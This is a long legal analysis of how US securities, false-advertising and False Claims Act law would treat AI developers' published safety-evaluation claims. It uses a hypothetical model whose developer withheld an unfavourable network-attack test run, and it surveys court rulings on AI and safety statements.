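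Suing over an omission is difficult in practice. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), investors complained that a drug company had expressed confidence in a multiple sclerosis treatment without revealing that the Food and Drug Administration had criticised the design of its trials. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for the company. It reasoned that sophisticated investors knew that companies and the regulator regularly have such exchanges, and could have known that the regulator preferred a different design. Model M's investors would have a better argument, because nothing public would have alerted them to the second run. But they would first have to learn of it, since a complaint must identify the particular facts the company left out.

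*Omnicare* was a section 11 case, so Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* (2016) called its application to section 10(b) an open question. The Second Circuit applied *Omnicare* to section 10(b) in *Sanofi*, the Ninth Circuit followed in 2017, and the judge in the GitLab case relied on it in 2025.

Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, conclude from the GitLab ruling that phrases such as "we believe" are an effective defence. The phrases did help GitLab, but the judge also found that the investors had not identified any hidden fact that undermined the company's opinions. The ruling therefore offers little protection to a developer with an unpublished test that undermines its stated opinions. In *Omnicare*, the Court had expressly refused to let such "magic words" excuse a misleading half-truth.

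### Forecasts

When someone makes a forecast, it cannot yet be false in the way a test score can. Federal law gives public companies extra protection for forward-looking statements, which include financial projections, management's plans, and the assumptions behind them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in the GitLab case that a company is not liable for such a statement if meaningful warnings accompanied it. Even without them, investors must show that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

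"The next version of Model M will stay below 10%" is a forecast. "We will add safeguards before any model exceeds 10%" is a plan, which may receive the same legal protection as a forecast. "We added safeguards before releasing Model M" describes the past, so the protection does not apply. Many sentences combine statements about the future with statements about the past or present, and courts then examine each part separately. If the developer writes that its current monitoring system blocks automated attacks and that it expects no serious misuse next year, only the expectation is a forecast.

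A warning may mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. For example, a developer whose model had just completed four exercises could mislead readers by warning that "future tests may find that Model M can complete some exercises". GitLab's investors made a similar argument about the company's warnings but lost because they offered no specific facts showing that the risks had already materialised.

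The statutory protection does not cover initial public offerings, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not rely on it for safety forecasts in their offering documents. They could still rely on an older judge-made rule that protects forecasts accompanied by specific warnings.

### Half-truths and silence

Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits false statements and omissions that make a company's statements misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) involved a company that owned a business storing a high-sulphur fuel oil. A new international rule was about to restrict the oil's use in ships, but Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. When it later announced a fall in demand for storage, its share price dropped by about 41%. Investors argued that other regulations had required the company to disclose the threat.

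The Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even when the company had a legal duty to speak. Investors must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to a child telling them that he had dessert.

Model M's developer published the model's ten failed attempts at network attacks but not the second run. If it had published nothing about network attacks, its silence about the second run would have been a pure omission. The report is literally true, but a reader would naturally take it as a fair account of what the developer had found, and the second run changes that account. Investors could therefore argue that the report was a half-truth. The developer might reply that it described one dated test and never claimed it was the only one.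 That reply would be stronger if the report called the ten attempts "our first test". The U.S. Supreme Court deliberately left open when a statement counts as a misleading half-truth, so lower courts must decide such arguments case by case.

Investors made a similar accusation about physical safety after an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The self-driving car hit her and stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the investors' complaint in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), Cruise told the media that the car had come to a complete stop on impact and concealed what happened next. If so, Cruise described only the more reassuring part of the accident.

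The *Macquarie* ruling applies only to Rule 10b-5(b). Section 11 imposes liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce its own disclosure rules. A state could likewise punish a developer for omitting a test result that the state's AI law required, even if investors had no claim under Rule 10b-5(b).

### Phrases that courts have tested

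Courts have applied these rules to a growing number of statements about AI. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examined nine rulings on motions to dismiss in cases filed between January 2023 and June 2025. The courts dismissed all or part of the case in all nine rulings.

Some of the clearest contrasts are between statements by the same company. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes the case against Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers. *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (Jacobsen and Liu, 2026) discusses Tesla's driving software and GigaCloud, an online marketplace that said it used AI in its logistics.

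| Company | Wording | Ruling on the motion to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart | A "fairly magical thing" | Puffery |
| Upstart | "Significant advantage" over "traditional FICO-based models", which use standard credit scores | Specific enough to be false |
| Upstart | Able to "respond very dynamically" to economic changes | Specific enough to be false |
| GigaCloud | "Complex AI software" | Claim survived; former employees described manual calculations |
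| Tesla | "Superhuman" | Puffery |
| Tesla | Safety "bears out in the statistics" | Specific enough to be false, but the case failed |
| Cruise | "Fully driverless" | Not shown to be false, given how the companies had explained it |
| Cruise | "The human out of the loop" | Could be false |
| Cruise | "Level 4" | Could be false |
| Cruise | "Safer than a human driver" | Claim failed; the complaint offered no meaningful comparison with human drivers |
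| GitLab | "Already have 14 AI features" | A specific present fact, but nothing in the complaint contradicted it |

The Cruise rulings depended heavily on context. Investors said that "fully driverless" meant a car that needed no human help. The court disagreed, because GM and Cruise had consistently used the phrase to mean that no safety driver sat in the car, and had disclosed that remote staff assisted the fleet. The court treated "the human out of the loop" differently because Daniel Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, had used it to describe how the system operated, and a reasonable investor could conclude that no human was involved, even remotely.

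"Level 4" is a grade of automation defined by an engineering society. According to Pao and colleagues, the court found it hard to judge at such an early stage whether the cars met the technical criteria. It let the claims over this term continue against Cruise and two of its executives, but not against GM. Pao and colleagues conclude that technical language increases a company's legal risk, and expect some companies to become less precise in response. But a published definition shaped the result for both terms. The claims over "fully driverless" failed because the companies had publicly given the term a meaning that matched the facts, not because it was plain English.

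OpenAI's term "High" resembles "Level 4" in this respect. It comes from a published framework, so OpenAI could not easily dismiss "does not reach our High threshold" as sales talk. OpenAI could still argue that the classification is an opinion, because its framework calls for a holistic judgment. The Cruise litigation may eventually provide evidence on how a technical definition fares beyond the first stage of a case. *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* (Kim, 2026) reported in June that the investors had asked the court to let them sue as a class.

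The statement about GitLab's 14 features shows why it matters whether a claim fails for vagueness or for lack of evidence. The judge treated "already" having 14 features as a specific fact about the present, although accounts of the ruling, including National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025), list the statement among those the court dismissed as forecasts or puffery. She classed as puffery an executive's separate remark that he thought having 14 features was a "big differentiation". The investors' challenge to the number failed because they did not identify any feature that was unavailable when GitLab said it was available. Evidence that only ten features worked could have changed the result.

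Of these examples, Tesla's reference to statistics is the closest to a safety evaluation claim. "Superhuman" has no fixed measure, but a company that says safety "bears out in the statistics" invites investors to check them. The case still failed, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in December 2025. According to Pao and colleagues, the appeals court found that Elon Musk had claimed only that people could drive more safely with the software's help, not that the software drove more safely than people. Evidence about the software alone would therefore have addressed the wrong claim. An AI developer could similarly distinguish a model that is safe with its safeguards on from one that is safe without them.

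### Claims that tests prove something

A company that cites tests to support a claim also claims that the tests support it. This second claim may be false even if the first is true. For example, "Testing shows that Model M completes fewer than 10% of the exercises" would be misleading if the tests were too weak to show this, whatever the model's true success rate.

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement on substantiation requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they make it. What counts as reasonable depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could cause, the cost of better evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that level of proof.

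Model M's developer would struggle to meet this standard in an advertisement, because ten failures are too few to support its 10% figure. Running more exercises after publication would not fix this, because the developer needed the evidence before it published the claim. The FTC could therefore challenge the claim without proving that the model's success rate was 10% or more.

Reporting tests selectively can also be deceptive. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court largely upheld the FTC's findings against a pomegranate juice seller. The company had advertised a small study in which the juice appeared to reduce arterial plaque by 30%, without mentioning a later, much larger study that found no significant benefit overall. Model M's developer similarly published the smaller run and withheld the larger one.

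Competitors have a harder task under the Lanham Act because they normally have to prove that a claim is false, not just that the advertiser lacked support for it. The Second Circuit explained an exception in *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992). If an advertisement says that tests prove a claim, a competitor can win by showing that the tests do not prove it, because they are unreliable or prove something else.

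Quaker State advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better from wear at start-up. Its tests showed that the oil reached the engine parts faster. But Castrol argued that oil left over from the previous journey protected the engine in the meantime, and the tests that measured wear directly found no advantage for Quaker State. The court upheld an order stopping the advertisements.

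The same gap can exist between an AI test and the danger it is meant to measure. A model that fails questions about laboratory protocols may still help someone make a weapon in other ways. When OpenAI wrote that its results for GPT-5.3-Codex indicated that "we can rule out High", it was also claiming that certain tests supported a broader conclusion. If a developer put such a sentence in an advertisement, a competitor could challenge the inference from the tests without access to the model.

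The FTC has already applied this reasoning to claims about the accuracy of AI products. In 2025, it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was only 53% accurate on general content, little better than a coin toss. The agency alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing, but Workado sold the tool for much wider use. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims when it makes them.

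Texas reached a settlement in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate", meaning a rate of serious factual errors, of less than one per 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate, which Pieces denied. By the rule of three, the company would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe errors to support such a rate with 95% confidence. It would also have needed a clear definition of "severe" and a reliable way to find such errors. The settlement requires Pieces to explain what such figures mean and how it calculated them, or to have an independent auditor check them.

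Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, but the cases show that a regulator can treat an AI performance figure much like any other advertised number.

### Contested science and system cards

Developers could argue that their conclusions belong to a scientific debate that judges should leave alone. Their best support is *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2013. ONY sold a drug that helps premature babies breathe. The maker of a competing drug sponsored a study, published in a peer-reviewed journal, which reported that babies given ONY's product were about 50% more likely to die. ONY sued for false advertising, arguing that the authors used poor methods and left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital.

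The court rejected the claim. It accepted that a scientific conclusion can be true or false, but treated conclusions about unsettled questions as closer to opinions, which other scientists should test and criticise. The ruling protects a conclusion if the data behind it is not fraudulent, the publication accurately describes its data and methods, and the subject is one of genuine scientific disagreement. The rival's marketers could also distribute the study's conclusions, as long as they did not misrepresent them.

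A system card resembles such a study in some ways. It describes experiments and discusses their limits, and researchers disagree about whether a test score shows that a model is dangerous. A developer could therefore argue that "these results suggest Model M cannot attack networks on its own" deserves the same protection as the study's conclusion about the two drugs.

The argument is weaker for most system cards, because companies publish them without peer review when they release a product, and customers are part of the audience. Many also leave out information that other scientists would need to criticise the conclusions, such as full details of elicitation. The ruling also would not protect an invented score or a false description of the test, because it covers only conclusions drawn from honestly reported data.

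The case of Model M's withheld run is less certain. The ten failures were real, and ONY lost even though it accused the study's authors of omitting important data. The developer could say that it accurately described the data it used. A challenger could reply that readers cannot properly criticise a conclusion when the developer has hidden another run of the same test. The outcome might depend on whether the system card implied that the ten attempts were all the evidence the developer had.

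The developer's protection would shrink further if it moved the conclusion from the system card into its sales material. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), the Fifth Circuit considered a sales brochure suggesting that a competitor's plastic released chemicals that act like oestrogen. The sellers cited *ONY* and argued that scientists disagreed about the question. The court refused to protect them because they had made the claims in advertising aimed at customers, without describing the methods and limits as a scientific article would. A developer that wrote "tests show Model M cannot attack your network" on its sales page would be in a similar position, even if its system card discussed every weakness of the tests.

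## How specific an accusation of falsity must be

Even if a safety claim is definite enough to be false, a judge may dismiss a lawsuit over it because the complaint, the document that begins the case, accuses the company too vaguely. Plaintiffs usually have to make their accusation specific enough, which is called the particularity requirement, before they can see any of the company's internal documents.

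### Rule 9(b)

In most federal lawsuits, a complaint needs only a short and plain statement of the claim. Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is stricter for fraud, where the accuser "must state with particularity the circumstances constituting fraud or mistake". But the rule allows more general allegations about knowledge and intent.

In *Kearns v. Ford Motor Company* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, listed three purposes of the rule. First, it ensures that defendants know what they have to answer, and discourages people from suing in the hope of discovering wrongdoing they don't yet know about. Second, it protects reputations. Third, it spares courts and companies the cost of cases with no factual basis.

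William Kearns bought a "certified" used car and accused Ford of exaggerating how safe these cars were and how rigorously it inspected them. He did not specify what the advertisements said, when he saw them, or which ones persuaded him. He repeated a sales pitch about "rigorously inspected" vehicles but did not say who made it or when. The court upheld the dismissal of his case without deciding whether the cars were any safer than others.

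Mark Trammell's complaint about a packet of liquorice was much more specific. The label said the product was free of artificial flavours, but Trammell alleged that a laboratory had found an artificial form of malic acid in it. He named the shop, the month of purchase, the laboratory and the date of the test. He also explained that the laboratory had looked for a form of the molecule that natural malic acid never contains. The Ninth Circuit revived his case in *Trammell v. KLN Enterprises, Inc* (2026) because the company could tell from these details exactly what it had to refute. The judges contrasted his complaint with earlier ones that mentioned laboratory tests but left out basic details, such as which laboratory had done them.

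### Additional requirements for investors

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made the standard stricter for private lawsuits under the Securities Exchange Act. Congress wanted to reduce meritless suits, according to a conference report quoted by FindLaw. The Act's pleading rules, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–4*, require investors to specify each statement they say was misleading and explain why. If they make an allegation on "information and belief", meaning that they believe it without direct knowledge, they must give all the facts behind that belief. They must also plead facts that create a "strong inference" that the defendant had the required knowledge.

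While a motion to dismiss is pending, the Act also suspends discovery, the process in which each side can demand the other's documents. A judge can make an exception only for a specific request needed to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice. The company must keep relevant documents in the meantime, but investors generally can't read them.

These pleading rules do not apply to claims about registration statements under section 11 of the Securities Act, but courts often apply Rule 9(b) anyway if the complaint describes fraud.

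### False Claims Act and California cases

Rule 9(b) also applies to whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act. The test that the Ninth Circuit applied in Trammell's liquorice case comes from one such suit, *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011). If the federal government bought access to Model M under a contract that required a success rate below 10%, a whistleblower would have to describe the false assurance in detail and connect it to a request for payment.

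Appeals courts disagree about how much the whistleblower must know about the billing. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, generally expects details of an actual false claim for payment. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits accept details of the scheme and reliable signs that the company submitted such claims. The stricter approach could defeat a suit by the engineer who ran Model M's second test, because someone in that job might never see an invoice.

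Under California's Unfair Competition Law, how detailed an accusation must be depends on which court hears the case. Kearns sued in state court, but Ford had the case moved to federal court. He argued that Rule 9(b) should not apply because California's courts don't use it for consumer claims. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because federal courts follow federal procedure even when they apply state law. Kearns also could not avoid the rule by calling Ford's conduct "unfair" or accusing Ford of withholding information, because his whole complaint described a single course of fraud. The Ninth Circuit (2016) similarly rejected a customer's claim against Symantec, which sold antivirus software, because she had not identified a specific false statement that she had read and relied on.

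California's state courts require only "reasonable particularity". In *People of the State of California v. The Kroger Co* (2025), a tentative ruling by the Santa Barbara Superior Court, local prosecutors had accused a supermarket company of understating the calories in its bread. Kroger wanted them to show that its figures were wrong under all six calculation methods that federal rules allow. The court did not require this, but it found some of the claims too vague. It let the prosecutors amend the complaint and told them to give at least one example of a product, the false words on its nutrition panel and the true facts. They didn't have to set out their evidence. The court also noted that, in a state case about a scheme to mislead customers, the complaint need not quote every deceptive statement.

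A plaintiff can sometimes avoid explaining a deception by alleging a different violation. In the Ninth Circuit's *Davidson v. Sprout Foods, Inc.* (2024), parents complained about baby-food labels that advertised nutrients such as protein and fibre. Their fraud claims failed because they had not explained why the food was harmful. However, California had adopted a federal ban on such labels on food for children under two, and the court let the parents pursue a claim that Sprout had broken the ban. Similarly, if a law required developers to publish every test run, a plaintiff suing over Model M's missing run could rely on the developer's failure to publish it, without explaining how the omission misled anyone.

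### Two complaints about Model M

Suppose Model M's developer published its claim in a system card on 15 September 2026, with the details of the ten failed attempts. An investor who bought shares the following week now sues under section 10(b). The first draft of the complaint says:

> In 2026, the defendant repeatedly assured the public that Model M was safe. These assurances greatly exaggerated the model's safety. In fact, Model M posed serious cyber risks, which the defendant concealed from investors.

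A judge would almost certainly dismiss this. The developer couldn't tell whether to defend its ten attempts, its safeguards, or a remark by its chief executive. The draft also gives no fact that would make any of these assurances false. The investor's lawyer tries again:

> On 15 September 2026, the defendant stated in the system card for its online service that "with safeguards off and stated tools, Model M completes fewer than 10% of a fixed set of network-attack exercises". The defendant also reported that version 1.0 had failed ten out of ten exercises on 1 September, and that any success would have blocked publication. This was misleading because the defendant omitted a larger test. On 8 September, its staff ran version 1.0, with safeguards off, on 20 exercises from the same list, using the same tools and step limit but a better prompt. In four of the 20 exercises, the model broke into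 the network and retrieved the hidden file without human help, a success rate of 20%. A former engineer on the defendant's cyber-testing team, who ran the second test, provided this information.

This version is specific enough to satisfy Rule 9(b), although the investor would still have to address knowledge and materiality. The investor is accusing the developer of a half-truth, so they do not have to prove that the true success rate is 10% or more, which the second run alone would not establish.

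Each item in Model M's testing record supplies a detail that the second complaint needs.

| Item in the record | Detail in the complaint | Possible reply if the detail were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | Version 1.0, safeguards off | "That was a different system" |
| Capability | Breaking into a network without human help | "A person did the difficult part" |
| Threshold | 10%, compared with a result of 20% | "Our claim allowed for that many successes" |
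| Test set | Both runs drew on the same list | "The second set was easier" |
| Elicitation | Same tools and step limit, better prompt | "The second run used extra tools" |
| Scoring rule | The model retrieved the hidden file | "It made only partial progress" |
| Attempts | No successes in ten, then four in 20 | "It succeeded once by luck" |
| Decision rule | Any success in the first run would have blocked publication | "We never treated a few successes as important" |
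| Date and deployment | Second run on 8 September; system card for the online service on 15 September | "The test came later, or concerned another product" |

The developer could still dispute some of these details, for example by arguing that the decision rule applied only to the first run, or that the better prompt made the second run a different test. But the judge would then be considering a specific disagreement about a known test.

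### When the evidence is inside the company

The record contains no account of how the investor learned about the second run. Trammell could buy the liquorice and send it to a laboratory, but the public cannot buy access to Model M with its safeguards off, and the developer keeps the results of the second run in its internal files. The investor could obtain them through discovery, but has to describe the run before discovery begins.

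#### Former employees and whistleblowers

Investors' lawyers often interview former employees and cite them anonymously in the complaint as confidential witnesses. In securities cases, the Ninth Circuit requires enough detail about each witness's job to show that the person is reliable and had first-hand knowledge. Vague accounts don't help much. According to Law360, a witness in the Tesla case said that the Autopilot department "absolutely" knew Elon Musk's statements were exaggerations. The court found this too vague to show that the statements were false.

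More concrete evidence helped investors in Opendoor, a company that buys and resells homes. Opendoor had said that its pricing algorithm could adjust to changing economic conditions. According to *AI Claims and Disclosures* (Atleson, Walker and Forni, 2026), former employees said that the algorithm was "never accurate" and that pricing analysts had instructions to ignore its initial price. The judge found this enough to allege that the statement was false, but not that the company knew it was false. The claim went ahead because the statement also appeared in the company's stock-market offering documents.

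An anonymous witness can also turn out to be unreliable. In *City of Livonia v. Boeing* (2013), investors accused Boeing of hiding failed stress tests on a new airliner. Their complaint cited an engineer who supposedly had direct access to the test files. He later denied this and said he had never worked for Boeing. The judge dismissed the case. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal and criticised the investors' lawyers for failing to check the story themselves.

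Employees with evidence may stay silent because they fear losing their jobs or breaking a confidentiality agreement. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who assess or manage the most serious AI risks when they report a suspected violation of the law, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or suitable people inside the company, but the statute does not list investors' lawyers or journalists. Other laws may protect people who help with a lawsuit, but Model M's engineer would have a clearer legal position if she reported the run to the attorney general. The attorney general could then investigate, though the investor might never hear about the report.

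#### Outside tests and incident reports

An independent evaluation could replace the engineer's evidence. If an evaluator ran all 100 exercises on version 1.0 under the stated conditions and reported 30 successes, the investor could identify the test and explain why its result contradicted the 10% claim. A November test could still show that the claim was false in September if the model and its software had not changed, but it would not show that the developer knew the claim was false.

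Courts have considered how far outside analysis can substitute for internal records. Investors accused the chipmaker Nvidia of understating its dependence on cryptocurrency miners. They relied partly on former employees and a consulting firm's estimate of Nvidia's sales to miners. The Ninth Circuit let part of the case proceed in 2023. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the appeal in December 2024 without ruling on the question.

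A plaintiff may also need to show less in a complaint than at trial. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Limits FDCA's Preclusive Sweep at Pleading Stage in Food Mislabeling Case* (2025) describes a supplement whose label claimed no calories or carbohydrates. An independent laboratory allegedly found 51 calories and more than five grams of carbohydrates per serving. The Ninth Circuit held that the buyer did not have to allege that the laboratory followed the official sampling method to keep federal law from blocking the lawsuit at this stage. In NutraIngredients' *Consumer testing gains legal traction in supplement labeling suit revival* (2025), a lawyer said the buyer would still need to use that method to win at trial.

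This suggests that an outside test of Model M doesn't have to settle every question before a lawsuit begins. But the supplement ruling concerned a conflict between state and federal law, not Rule 9(b). The claim about Model M also specifies its tools, so a test with different tools might not contradict it.

Incident reports are less useful for this purpose. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but it exempts those reports from the state's public-records law. Four successes in a simulated network would probably not count as a critical incident either. If Model M broke into a real bank, a news report might show that it had a dangerous ability, but would not show how often it had completed the exercises.

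#### Government investigations

Government agencies can often demand documents before they sue, and the Reform Act's pleading rules and suspension of discovery apply only to private lawsuits. Two cases that Atleson and colleagues describe show the kind of internal facts that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can allege. In 2024, the investment adviser Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty to settle charges that it had claimed AI capabilities it did not have. In 2025, the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping company Nate, alleging that he raised over $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the SEC, contract workers completed virtually all of them by hand, and Saniger staged product demonstrations that hid this from investors.

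California has already subpoenaed OpenAI in one of the 2026 disputes. A government subpoena for Model M's test records could uncover the second run, but investors would not automatically get those records. Some judges have let investors see documents that a company had already given to the government, as in the WorldCom fraud case in 2002, while others have refused.

#### Facts only the defendant knows

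Many courts relax Rule 9(b) when only the defendant has the relevant facts. In *Neubronner v. Milken* (1993), the Ninth Circuit let such a plaintiff plead on information and belief, but still required the complaint to state the facts behind that belief. The investor could allege, for example, that the developer had probably seen other successes, because an outside evaluator using the same tools had found 30 successes in 100 attempts. Alleging only that AI companies often hide bad results would not be enough.

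This exception therefore helps someone who already has partial evidence. It does little for an investor who doesn't know a second run took place. The Reform Act also requires plaintiffs to state all the facts behind a belief, which makes it even harder to base an accusation on suspicion.

### The case for and against strict particularity

The best argument for strict particularity is that a bad outcome doesn't prove an earlier statement was false. Suppose a criminal uses Model M to attack a hospital in 2027, and the developer's shares fall. Investors may believe the company lied about the model's safety, but one successful attack is compatible with a success rate below 10% on the exercises. If a vague accusation were enough to begin discovery, an honest developer might have to search years of internal messages or pay to settle a weak case.

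Businesses make a similar argument about consumer suits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief *Bounthon v. The Procter & Gamble Co* (2026) argues that dismissing meritless cases early also benefits customers and employees. The plaintiffs in that case allegedly tested three tampons and found an unspecified amount of organic fluorine. The Chamber is a business lobby with an obvious interest in making companies harder to sue, but discovery does cost money.

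The argument against strict particularity is that it protects the companies that publish least. Suppose Model M's developer had written only that it had "tested Model M extensively and was comfortable releasing it". The engineer could reveal the same second run, but it would contradict no published threshold, test set or decision rule. A careful developer that publishes these details gives its critics much more material for a specific complaint than a vague one does, so publishing more is safe only if the developer also reports the unfavourable results.

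A strict particularity requirement is therefore easier to justify for liquorice than for frontier AI. A judge could limit the cost by ordering a developer to hand over only a list of every run made on the named exercises before the publication date. For Model M, that list might fit on one page and would include the second run. But the Reform Act does not let investors obtain such a list just to improve their complaint, so investors suing under section 10(b) would still need to learn about the second run from someone else.

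## What the speaker knew when making the claim

An investor who can describe Model M's second run in detail may still lose, because several laws also require proof of scienter, the state of mind of the people behind the system card. The system card, published on 15 September, reported ten failed attempts and left out the run of 8 September, in which the model completed four of 20 exercises. There are three possible explanations:

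- *Unaware:* the author of the claim had never heard of the second run.
- *Discounted:* he knew about the run but thought the new prompt had given the model hints, so he judged the result unreliable.
- *Concealed:* he knew about the run and thought it was sound, but left it out because it would have delayed the release.

Readers saw the same words in each case, but the developer's liability may differ.

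### Intent and recklessness under Rule 10b-5

The U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that investors suing under section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 must show that the speaker intended to deceive them, not just that the speaker was careless. The Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough, but the federal appeals courts accept it. They define it narrowly, as ignoring a danger of misleading people that was so obvious the speaker must have been aware of it.

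In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), the Supreme Court defined the "strong inference" of knowledge that an investor's complaint must create. Investors accused the chief executive of Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, of saying that demand for its main product was strong when it was falling. The Court told judges to consider all the alleged facts together and compare the fraudulent explanation with the innocent ones. The inference of fraud must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference". Investors can therefore continue if the two inferences are equally compelling, but at trial they must prove that fraud was more likely than not.

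Suppose the complaint about Model M alleges only that an engineer ran the second test. A judge would probably dismiss the case, because the result may never have left her team, and that is more plausible than fraud. But if the engineer says she presented the four successes to the release committee on 11 September, with the author in the room, it is hard to believe he didn't know about them. The developer might then argue that he had discounted the run, which would be much more plausible if somebody had criticised the prompt before the system card came out.

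### Honest belief under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act covers people who seek government money with actual knowledge that their claim is false, in deliberate ignorance of whether it is true, or in reckless disregard of the truth. A whistleblower does not have to prove specific intent to defraud.

*United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) concerned pharmacies that sold drugs to many customers at a discount but allegedly reported higher prices to the government as their "usual and customary" ones. A lower court had ruled for the pharmacies because a reasonable person could have read that phrase their way, whatever the companies believed. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. It held that the False Claims Act's knowledge requirement depends on what the defendant actually believed when it submitted the claim, so a reasonable interpretation that its lawyers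 think of later is not a defence.

Suppose a federal agency buys access to Model M under a contract that requires a success rate below 10%, and the developer relies on the system card to request payment. If the card's author sincerely believed that hints had produced the four successes, he did not knowingly make a false claim, even if he was wrong. If he believed the run was sound, a credible scientific objection that his lawyers find a year later cannot protect him. Similarly, if a contract used a vague term from a safety framework, such as "meaningful" help to novices, the vagueness would not protect a developer whose staff believed that their model gave such help.

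### Laws that require little or no proof of knowledge

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can have less to prove than investors do. Two provisions of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, one on obtaining money through misstatements and one on deceptive business practices in the sale of securities, require the SEC to prove only negligence. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980).

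The Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove that an advertiser meant to deceive. California's Unfair Competition Law likewise covers misleading advertising by a company that believed what it said. The state's false-advertising law covers statements that the company knew were untrue, or would have known were untrue with reasonable care. But customers who complain only that a company failed to mention a defect may have to show that it knew about the defect when it sold the product. The Ninth Circuit required this in *Wilson v. Hewlett-Packard* (2012), a case about laptops that allegedly overheated. A developer unaware of a defect would therefore face more legal risk from what its advertising said than from what it omitted. California's SB 53 makes an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

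Section 11 of the Securities Act is the strictest of these laws towards the company itself. It applies to the registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before offering shares to the public. If the statement contains a material falsehood or half-truth, or leaves out a material fact the law required, buyers can sue without proving that anyone at the company knew of the problem or was careless. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described the company's liability as "virtually absolute", even for innocent mistakes. A mistake in Model M's system card would fall under Section 11 only if the developer repeated it in the registration statement.

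The company can defend itself by showing that a particular buyer already knew the truth, or that the shares fell for another reason. Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement in question, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023).

Directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and others can escape liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), a judge rejected this defence from underwriters who had accepted the managers' answers without checking the company's records. An underwriter who asked Model M's developer whether there had been any other tests, and accepted "no" without looking at the logs, could lose the defence for the same reason.

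The table assumes that leaving out the second run made a material statement misleading, and that the developer made the statement in a setting the law covers.

| Law | Unaware | Discounted | Concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5, investors | No, unless the author was reckless or a colleague's knowledge counts | No, if he sincerely doubted the run and was not reckless | Yes |
| False Claims Act | No, unless he was reckless or avoided finding out | No, if he sincerely believed the claim and did not ignore a serious risk that it was false | Yes |
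| Section 17(a), negligence provisions, SEC | Only if reasonable care would have revealed the run | Only if his judgment was careless | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission Act and California's Unfair Competition Law | Yes for a misleading statement; a pure omission may require knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Section 11, against the company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 11, against directors and underwriters | No, if they investigated reasonably and still missed the run | No, if they investigated and had good reason to agree with him | Yes, unless a reasonable investigation would have missed the run |

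The developer could still defend leaving out the discounted run under Section 11 by proving that the prompt gave the model hints that made the result worthless, since the omission might then not have misled anyone. The run's actual quality matters more under Section 11 than the author's opinion of it, though that opinion could be a complete defence under the False Claims Act.

### Records that show knowledge

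Executives rarely write down that they intend to mislead investors, so courts usually infer intent from ordinary business records. A dated test log for Model M would show when the second run took place and who opened the results. If the author opened them on 12 September, he cannot plausibly say he was unaware of them on 15 September.

A release memo shows what information the decision-makers had. Suppose a memo dated 10 September says that the new prompt "names the vulnerable program" and recommends repeating the test without that hint. It supports its author's claim that he discounted the run for a scientific reason. The same memo would look like an excuse if it were dated 20 September, when the system card was already public. Staff probably took the objection seriously if they then repeated the test with a corrected prompt. If they never did, they may have been looking for a reason to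 ignore the result.

A developer's own rules can make it harder to believe that it doubted a result's importance. This developer had a rule that any success in the first run would block publication. The rule didn't cover the second run, but it makes it difficult to argue that nobody considered the four successes in that run important.

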